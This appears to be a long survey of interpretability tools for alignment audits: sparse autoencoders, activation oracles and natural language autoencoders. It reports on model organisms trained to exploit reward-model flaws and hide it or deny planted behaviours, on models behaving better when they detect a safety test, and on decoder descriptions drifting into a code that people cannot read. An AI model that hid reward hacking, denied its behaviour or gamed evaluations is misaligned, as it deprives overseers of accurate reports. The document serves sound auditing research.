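# Trained activation decoders and sparse autoencoder features as tools for finding unexpected concepts in language models

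## Activations, features and model audits

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits each list into a few components, and a person then infers what each component means from sample texts. Another tool is a second language model trained to describe the numbers in words. Both can help investigators who don't know in advance what they will find, as is usual when checking a new model for behavior its developers never intended.

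### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models, released openly in 2024, use a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers.

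*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of what happens in the stack. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, then, the vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what text comes next.

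Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Attention is why a single token can be worth inspecting. By the middle layers, the vector at a line break may hold information about much of the preceding conversation.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The tools covered here nearly always use activations from the residual stream. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers. A conversation of a thousand tokens, or a page or two of English, therefore produces 80,000 activations containing about 655 million numbers in total.

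### Directions and superposition

Each of the 8,192 coordinates probably doesn't represent a single concept, such as French or anger, because every layer mixes all the coordinates together when it takes its input from the stream and again when it adds its output. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that writes exactly the same text from completely different numbers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) infer that a concept should spread over many coordinates, with its strength in each roughly equal to its total strength divided by the square root of the vector's length. For Llama 3 70B, that is about one ninetieth of the total.

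Real models depart from this somewhat. A few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other, which the same three researchers tentatively attribute to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. They also trained models with random rotations built in, so that the stream and the layers used different coordinates. Those models performed as well as ordinary ones, so a model doesn't need the outliers to perform well.

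Directions do seem to carry meaning, where a direction is a fixed pattern across all the coordinates. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is then a direction that represents gender. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the products. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, scaled by how strongly that concept is present.

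In a space with 8,192 dimensions, at most 8,192 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but far more can be at nearly right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. This caused interference, in which one concept's presence registers as a faint presence of others. Concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so the benefit of storing more concepts can outweigh the interference.

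These two hypotheses explain why discovering unexpected concepts is harder than it looks. Investigators who already have a concept in mind can collect texts with and without it, then subtract one set's average activations from the other's to get a usable direction. They can't collect such texts for a concept they haven't thought of, so a person or a tool must first propose directions, and there may be far more of these than coordinates.

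Researchers challenged part of this picture in late 2026. Much of the original evidence for superposition was that many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that such neurons in that model resulted from flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools, and not from superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a recent open language model and found that most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

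These results concern neurons rather than the coordinates of the residual stream, so the rotation argument still applies to the vectors that the two kinds of tool read. The results do weaken the claim that one has to learn a new set of directions before reading any activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues similarly report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

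### Audits and model organisms

An alignment audit checks an AI system for hidden or unintended behavior, such as a habit of flattering users or a secret loyalty to some country. Developers run such audits before releasing a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's use of a trained decoder in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor can work from the outside, by prompting the model and reading its replies, or from the inside, by reading its activations.

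Auditing tools are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because any hidden behaviors those models have are unknown. If a tool finds nothing, it may have failed, or there may have been nothing to find. The standard solution is to test the tool on a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behavior. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for species that are harder to study.

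Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an influential early audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who called it an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the model's objective, then tried to identify it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

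One game with one model gives little basis for ranking tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models around 14 behaviors. They instilled each behavior in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit it, because otherwise the models often admitted the behavior when asked, which made them unsuitable for testing whether a tool helps. An investigator agent, which is a language model agent with a given set of tools, then audits each model. Comparing the agent's success with and without a tool estimates how much the tool helps.

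A model organism is a stand-in, and the way researchers train it affects which tools look good. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two organisms that displayed the same planted behavior about equally often, roughly 71% of the time. One chatted normally, while the other fell into repeating itself on everyday questions. Such damage matters for scoring tools because, across 19 organisms in that suite, better general knowledge correlated (0.76) with behavior that showed up more clearly under the logit lens, a simple tool that converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into next-token scores. Narrow training can also make detection too easy by leaving a trace in the activations so obvious that any tool reading them will find it.

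Absolute success rates on model organisms are therefore somewhat suspect. Comparisons between two tools on the same organisms are more reliable, but a peculiarity of the organisms' training may still favor one tool.

### Testing and discovery

Audits mix two activities that call for different tools. In testing, the investigator names a property and asks whether the model has it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a researcher asking a decoder about a given activation, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The question matters because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than it would in use. Researchers can roughly check the answers by seeing whether "yes" is more common on transcripts of tests than on transcripts of everyday use. But even when the answers are accurate, the investigator learns nothing about properties nobody named.

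Open-ended discovery means looking for what a model represents without a prior hypothesis about what it is. The same researchers describe an example from the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. The team ran a decoder that describes activations unprompted. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker, well before the reply began. The prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to explain this, because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. Transcripts with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish showed the same pattern, each with its own language.

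The team began to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched and found such data. They remark that it is difficult to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. This seems right, because nobody would ask whether a model takes an English-speaking user for a Russian without some prior reason to suspect it. A leading question can also give the decoder a cue for a plausible guess, while an unprompted description has no such cue.

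Still, the team in the Russian case had a visible symptom and lacked only the cause, so this wasn't discovery from nothing. Most trials on model organisms aren't either, for a different reason. The investigator agent in *AuditBench* starts without a hypothesis, but it is told that the target has a planted behavior, and it gets no credit for anything else it may correctly notice. In a real audit, investigators don't get that hint and can't assume that one answer is enough.

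### Two ways to read an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it has some strength on any given token, usually zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. Investigators don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, which makes it useful for finding unexpected ones. The features come without names, so an investigator names each one by reading its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these were nearly all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another fired on trains, ferries, tunnels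 and wormholes, and the researchers named it "transit infrastructure".

An activation decoder is a language model trained to turn the activations of another model, the target, into text. One kind, the activation oracle (AO), answers an investigator's questions about the activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a target trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers insert the target's activations into the oracle's prompt beside a question about the word, and the oracle answers "tree". The other kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation without being asked a question. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. The Russian case used an NLA. Using an oracle is closer to testing than using an NLA is, because somebody has to think of the question,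 although it can be as broad as asking what the target is trying to do.

For open-ended discovery, the choice between SAEs and decoders depends on whether each tool surfaces concepts the investigator hadn't thought of, in a form the investigator will recognize. It also depends on which concepts each tool misses. An SAE can express only what its dictionary contains, and a decoder can report only what it can put into words, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same concepts. A third factor is the resources needed for each finding, meaning a claim about the target model that an investigator reached with a tool and then confirmed by other means. Confirmation can take a large share of those resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's description of a passage on Korean history might get the dynasty right but name a king the passage never mentions, and an investigator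 needs time to catch such errors.

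## How sparse autoencoder features are searched

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of the target model's activations. After training fixes the dictionary, an investigator can see which directions are active on a text and work out what they represent. The investigator can miss a concept because the dictionary has no direction for it, or because they don't recognize what its direction represents.

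### Encoder, decoder and loss

Templeton and colleagues used a design with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Take an activation x, which is a vector of D numbers, and a dictionary of F features. For each feature i, the encoder computes a strength:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of D weights and cᵢ is a single number, both learned in training. The dot is the multiply-and-add measure of how strongly x points along wᵢ. Any negative result becomes zero, which means that the feature is off. The decoder then builds an approximation of the activation, written x̂, from the strengths:

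x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a learned vector that stays the same for every activation, and Σᵢ means a sum over all F features. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over the sample:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over all D coordinates. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty multiplies each strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of direction i. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without using fewer features. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a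 feature, and Templeton and colleagues treat the loss as only a proxy for that.

### A missing direction

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The target model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The dictionary can rebuild it exactly as 2·d₃, with a total strength of 2, or as 1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂, with a total strength of 2.8. Training favors an encoder that turns on d₃ alone, because the two differ only in their penalty, which is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second.

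Such an encoder has to learn weights that differ from the feature directions. If it only measured how far the activation (1.2, 1.6) points along each direction, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and all three features would be active. With w₁ = (1, −0.75) and c₁ = 0, for example, feature 1 has a strength of 1 on the activation (1, 0) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6).

Now suppose that training never found d₃. The SAE still rebuilds the activation perfectly from d₁ and d₂, and the inspector sees only two active features. Templeton and colleagues give an example that fits this case, in which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. An inspector might infer New York City from the two labels, but they could also suggest a text that is about some other big city and mentions the state.

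A coverage gap is a concept that the target model represents but that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. In the example, the missing concept is split between other features. A missing concept can also be left out of the reconstruction, as it would be if activations had a third coordinate that was zero in all of the feature directions. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may have missed up to 35% of it.

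Templeton and colleagues found gaps in their SAEs by checking whether concepts that the model clearly knew had features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text, so common chemical elements nearly always had one and rare elements didn't. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working features, because about 65% of its 34 million features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

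This is a problem for open-ended discovery because a behavior that nobody anticipated may well involve concepts that are rare in ordinary text, and those are the most likely to lack a feature. The features also depend on the training text, which for these SAEs contained no conversations in the chat format Claude uses.

### From prompt to hypothesis

The investigator starts by running the target model on a prompt, then passes the activations through the encoder and ranks the active features on each token by strength. The strongest feature in the largest Sonnet SAE on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was the one for that bridge. The next four fired on the word "bridge" in several languages, on phrases containing "Golden Gate", on the names of particular bridges, and on landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

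Ranking features by strength can miss ones that matter to the output. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by strength and the one for California 97th, yet both were among the five features whose removal most affected the answer. Templeton and colleagues found them by ranking features on attribution, a quick estimate of how much turning a feature off would change the model's preference between two possible next words. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Attribution is also calculated for a particular output, so it suits an investigator who has already seen the model do something odd.

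For each feature near the top of the list, the investigator reads the top-activating examples (Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20) or an automatic label, a short description written by another language model. Many of these features concern punctuation, syntax or particular words. To remove them, the investigator can run a set of related prompts, keep only the features active on all of them, and then drop any that are also active on contrasting prompts. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet a series of questions about itself and removed the features that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers had to choose to ask the model about itself, but they didn't have to think of ghosts beforehand. They warn that such features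 don't show that the model has bad intentions, since it might use a concept of harmful AI to explain that it isn't harmful.

The investigator then forms a hypothesis about what the feature represents and tests it on new prompts. For example, one feature fired on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a Python program, suggesting that it detected typos. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose, so the researchers narrowed the hypothesis to typos in code. When the feature also fired on division by zero, they broadened the hypothesis to errors in code generally.

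Steering tests whether the feature influences the model. When the researchers fixed the feature at a high value while the model read correct code, the model made up an error message. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

However, a steering result can have more than one explanation. In another test, the researchers told the model to forget a word, which its architecture doesn't allow, and the model replied that it had. They found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they held this feature at twice its maximum strength, the model gave the word and said it couldn't forget. But holding a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. The experiment therefore shows that the conflict feature can change the reply,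 but not that a conflict caused the false one.

An investigator agent can carry out the same steps, and some of the agents in *AuditBench* have an SAE tool. Whether a person or an agent does the search, it starts from chosen prompts or a chosen concept. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that current practice is therefore good for checking a hypothesis but poor for open-ended discovery. They propose a map that places features with similar labels near each other, so that an investigator can start from broad groups and zoom in. They tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and report modest finds, mostly groups of punctuation marks and interface symbols, along with a rare feature for dashes and list markers. Because the map is built from the labels, a mislabeled feature ends up in the wrong place.

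### Automatic labels

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so most inspections depend on automatic labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the method to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. The procedure has changed little since. Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT-5 mini the 16 passages on which a feature fired most strongly, put double angle brackets around the token where it fired, and asked for a short description. (A trained decoder can also write labels, directly from a feature's direction.)

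Even the formatting of the request to the labeling model can end up in the label. One of the researchers' labels describes command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another describes symbols inside such brackets. The labeling model seems to have mistaken the marks the researchers added for part of the text.

Researchers usually score a label by testing how well it predicts when the feature fires. In simulation, a second language model is given the label and a passage and predicts the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Most scores in the GPT-2 XL project were low, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. Detection is simpler because the second model only has to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Researchers also steer the feature and check whether the output changes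 as the label suggests, or ask people to rate the label, though Feldhus and Kopf find that human ratings are less common.

A single score can hide a bad label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four, each running from 0 to 1:

- Clarity is high if texts written to match the label activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if, among existing texts, those that match the label activate it more than those that don't.
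- Purity is high if strong firings occur only on matching texts.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the labeled concept more often.

They computed these scores for 1,000 random units at a time from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and got these averages:

| Units labeled | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
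|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features of a 16K SAE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features of a 65K SAE | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The drop in clarity from the smaller SAE to the larger one suggests a trade-off. A larger dictionary has fewer coverage gaps, but its features are more specific and labels describe them less precisely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. The faithfulness scores are all low, and the scores for neurons and features aren't strictly comparable because Puri and colleagues changed them by different methods.

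Low clarity often means that the label is close but not right. One feature, labeled "belt", fired on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. Texts that match the label tend to activate the feature, so it scores well on responsiveness and purity. But a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing, which don't activate the feature. An investigator skimming labels would have no reason to connect this one with experience. Other labels are too broad, and Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write generic summaries that miss what is particular to a feature.

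### One label, many features

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that an expert had labeled by hand in two small models and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". According to the expert's notes, these 101 weren't interchangeable, since some fired in algebra, some in scientific writing, and some predicted "are" or "were". On average, a reader who knows the label still has the equivalent of about seven candidate features to choose from.

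A high detection score doesn't show that a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because two features that fire on nearly the same texts and have the same label get nearly the same score. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of texts. In one text the feature fires and a similar feature doesn't, and in the other the reverse is true. A label that fits both features equally well would do no better than chance. The test needs about 32 times as many model calls as ordinary detection.

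The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for a whole dictionary. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural, so the features evidently came from a few narrow topics. Over half of the repeated labels also covered features in different layers, where some repetition is natural. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as bad but didn't measure them. The problem seems to take another form in the labels from Marcílio-Jr and Eler, which are a sentence or longer and rarely identical. Several of them describe arrows, bullets and similar symbols that mark menus or list items, and a reader can't easily tell from the wording how those features differ.

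A search for unexpected concepts can miss an unusual feature among dozens with the same dull label. Labels can also mislead because they are based on a feature's strongest examples, and its weaker firings can look quite different. For example, the transit feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues' possible reasons include that the model uses firing strength to represent confidence, that the SAE separates concepts imperfectly, and that the label was slightly wrong. They consider very weak firings unimportant because strong ones affect the model most. But they also report that features whose top examples are racist screeds can respond weakly to subtler discrimination. An auditor looking for subtle bias could easily dismiss such a feature after reading its label.

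Labels made from top examples also describe when a feature fires, not what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to work out which words each feature makes more likely. In Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words. The exact share depends on their cutoffs, and the other features may still represent something too abstract for a word list. When they removed a feature that passed, the score of its top word changed by medians of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed a comparable feature. This method gives investigators a second description of some features that doesn't depend on sample texts.

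### Reading neurons instead

The late-2026 work on neurons suggests that investigators may not need an SAE. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative firings, taken separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how many weak firings one counts. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its other firings seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The analysis had missed this because it covered only the preceding text.

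Templeton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, when they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features much easier to interpret. Apart from the different models, a likely reason is that Templeton and colleagues judged neurons by what made them fire, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, based on when it fires, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap read the neuron's output with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its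 intermediate layers.

If the argument holds, investigators could work without a dictionary and avoid the gaps left by one that is too small or trained on the wrong text. They could also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with several model organisms and report that it helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap still chose neurons by reading top-activating passages and automatic labels, with the J-lens as an addition, so the known failures of labels would remain. Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions of neurons predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires, but they tested this against random text. As with McCann's plural nouns, that doesn't show that a description can tell one neuron from similar ones.

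Searching neurons can miss concepts too. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, so a concept may have no single neuron to inspect. Neurons also don't capture what attention adds to the residual stream.

There may also be too many active neurons to read. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the main part of one model's MLPs with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 300 or so SAE features active on a token in Claude 3 Sonnet, because they cover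 every layer, while an SAE covers one layer and leaves out part of the activation. An investigator could also read only the strongest few neurons, as people already do with features, but would then need a way to rank neurons that doesn't put the unexpected ones too low on the list to be read.

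## How a trained decoder turns activations into text

An investigator who reads features or neurons gets a ranked list and has to work out what each item means, whereas an activation decoder produces sentences. Training the decoder is the hard part, because activations don't come with text describing them. Each activation needs a target text for the decoder to learn from, and designs differ mainly in where they get it.

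### Untrained decoders and LatentQA

The earliest decoders had no special training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on one prompt, copied an activation, and put it in place of a token's activation in a second prompt. If the second prompt is "Tell me facts about X", the copied activation goes in at X, and the model writes about what the activation represents to it. The second prompt contains none of the original text, so anything specific to that text must have come through the activation. The researchers used this method to see how a model resolves a name across its layers. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from successive layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

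Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, did much the same with a request to summarize a message, putting the activation where the message should be. They ran into a problem that also affects later decoders. Once a language model has written "Mount Everest", it may add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction, even if the activation contains nothing about tourism. To address this, they compared the probability of each word with and without the activation inserted. If a word is about as likely either way, it probably came from the model's general writing patterns.

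These methods insert a middle-layer activation at a point where the model never encounters one in ordinary use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents trained decoders as a response to this mismatch. Untrained methods can fail badly. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the topics of scientific documents from a small model's activations. When asked about the topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When prompted to continue an abstract instead, it produced some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

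In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. They knew the right answers because they controlled the target model's input. If the target is instructed to talk like a pirate, the answer to a question about its tone follows from the instruction, so nobody has to interpret the activations to write it. Another language model generated the instructions and questions. The decoder then learned to give the answers from the activations alone.

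### The activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues built the activation oracle the same way but trained it on much more varied data. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, a placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, and a question. For three layer 18 activations from a movie review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

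The oracle runs the prompt through its first two layers as usual. At each placeholder it now has an activation h of its own, to which the researchers add the target's activation v, rescaled to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives h′ = (3, 9). If v were (0, 2), the result would be the same, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. It can therefore take vectors of very different lengths without adjustment, including the difference between two activations or the direction of an SAE feature. The remaining layers process h′ like any other activation. Attention carries information from the placeholders to later tokens, and the oracle generates its answer one token at a time.

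Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, training inflated the activations at the placeholders about 100,000 times, so they switched to addition. (Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 does replace the activation, at an earlier layer.)

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 are questions from Pan and colleagues about a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. For some of these, the oracle sees activations only from the user's message, so it has to detect the system prompt's effects there. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions made from seven existing datasets, on matters such as whether a statement is true or which tense a verb is in. For the other 600,000, the oracle gets one or more activations from web text or a chat and has to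 produce the tokens just before or just after them, up to a few dozen. Any text can supply these examples without labels, because it already contains the answer.

A decoder can answer many questions by text inversion, meaning that it recovers the nearby text from the activations and then answers from that text alone. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to discourage this in the yes/no data, so two-thirds of those examples supply only one activation. Predicting the preceding tokens trains the decoder to recover text in this way, but it still seems to help. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that was 60% token prediction beat one without any on most of their measures, and the full million examples did better still. One possible reason is that token prediction makes the decoder read activations from all sorts of text, while the question sets cover a narrow range.

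The training activations all came from the original model, taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers. In an audit, the researchers apply the same oracle to fine-tuned copies of that model without training it further. They assume that the copies represent things in roughly the same way as the original.

### The natural language autoencoder

Labeled questions limit what a decoder can learn, since researchers can only ask about things they already know to be in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by making the activation itself the standard of success. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z. The reconstructor turns z back into an activation, written AR(z). Training adjusts both to reduce the average of this loss:

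L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The system is structured like an SAE, but it encodes an activation as a few hundred words of English instead of a list of feature strengths. Its encoder and decoder are each a large language model, whereas an SAE's are single layers of simple arithmetic.

The researchers tell the verbalizer that its prompt contains a vector and ask it for four or five short pieces of text describing that vector. They put the activation, scaled to a fixed length, in place of one special token's embedding (its initial vector). In the open models, they chose a length much greater than that of a normal embedding, which they suspect lets the activation pass nearly unchanged through the early layers to layers that can use it. The reconstructor has only as many layers as the target has up to the point where h was taken. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear transformation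 of its activation at the last token gives the estimate of h.

Training doesn't work if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude sees only the passage, not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to imitate another model's guesses about what the target might represent. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some are easy to see because the prompt suggests looking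 for genre, syntax, style and expected continuations, and finished NLAs write about these constantly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on activations without summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. If one description gives an error of 0.3 and another 0.5, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make better estimates. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start, because otherwise the descriptions could become a code that the reconstructor can decode but people can't read. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs began to write garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

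### What reconstruction measures

Researchers report an NLA's accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always returning h̄. The warm start brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each further gain taking many more steps than the last. These values are close to the 65% or more that the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained, but the models and layers differ, so the values don't support ranking the tools.

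Even two NLAs are hard to rank by FVE. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained information known to be in the text. Within a single training run, descriptions became more informative as FVE rose, but sometimes only slightly. On one test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

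A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that FVE compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the description's claims are true. A description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty could still lead the reconstructor to nearly the right activation. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev, who arrived at the same design independently, had early evidence of this problem. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the decoder at identifying what kind of text an activation came from. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the training loop worked.

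The words seem to carry the information through their ordinary meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, FVE fell only a little, which would be unlikely if the descriptions relied on a private code. FVE fell much more when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictions, so some of the contradictory claims apparently helped reconstruction, perhaps because the verbalizer includes several possibilities when it is uncertain. An investigator may therefore misread a description by treating it as a single coherent account.

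### One activation, read both ways

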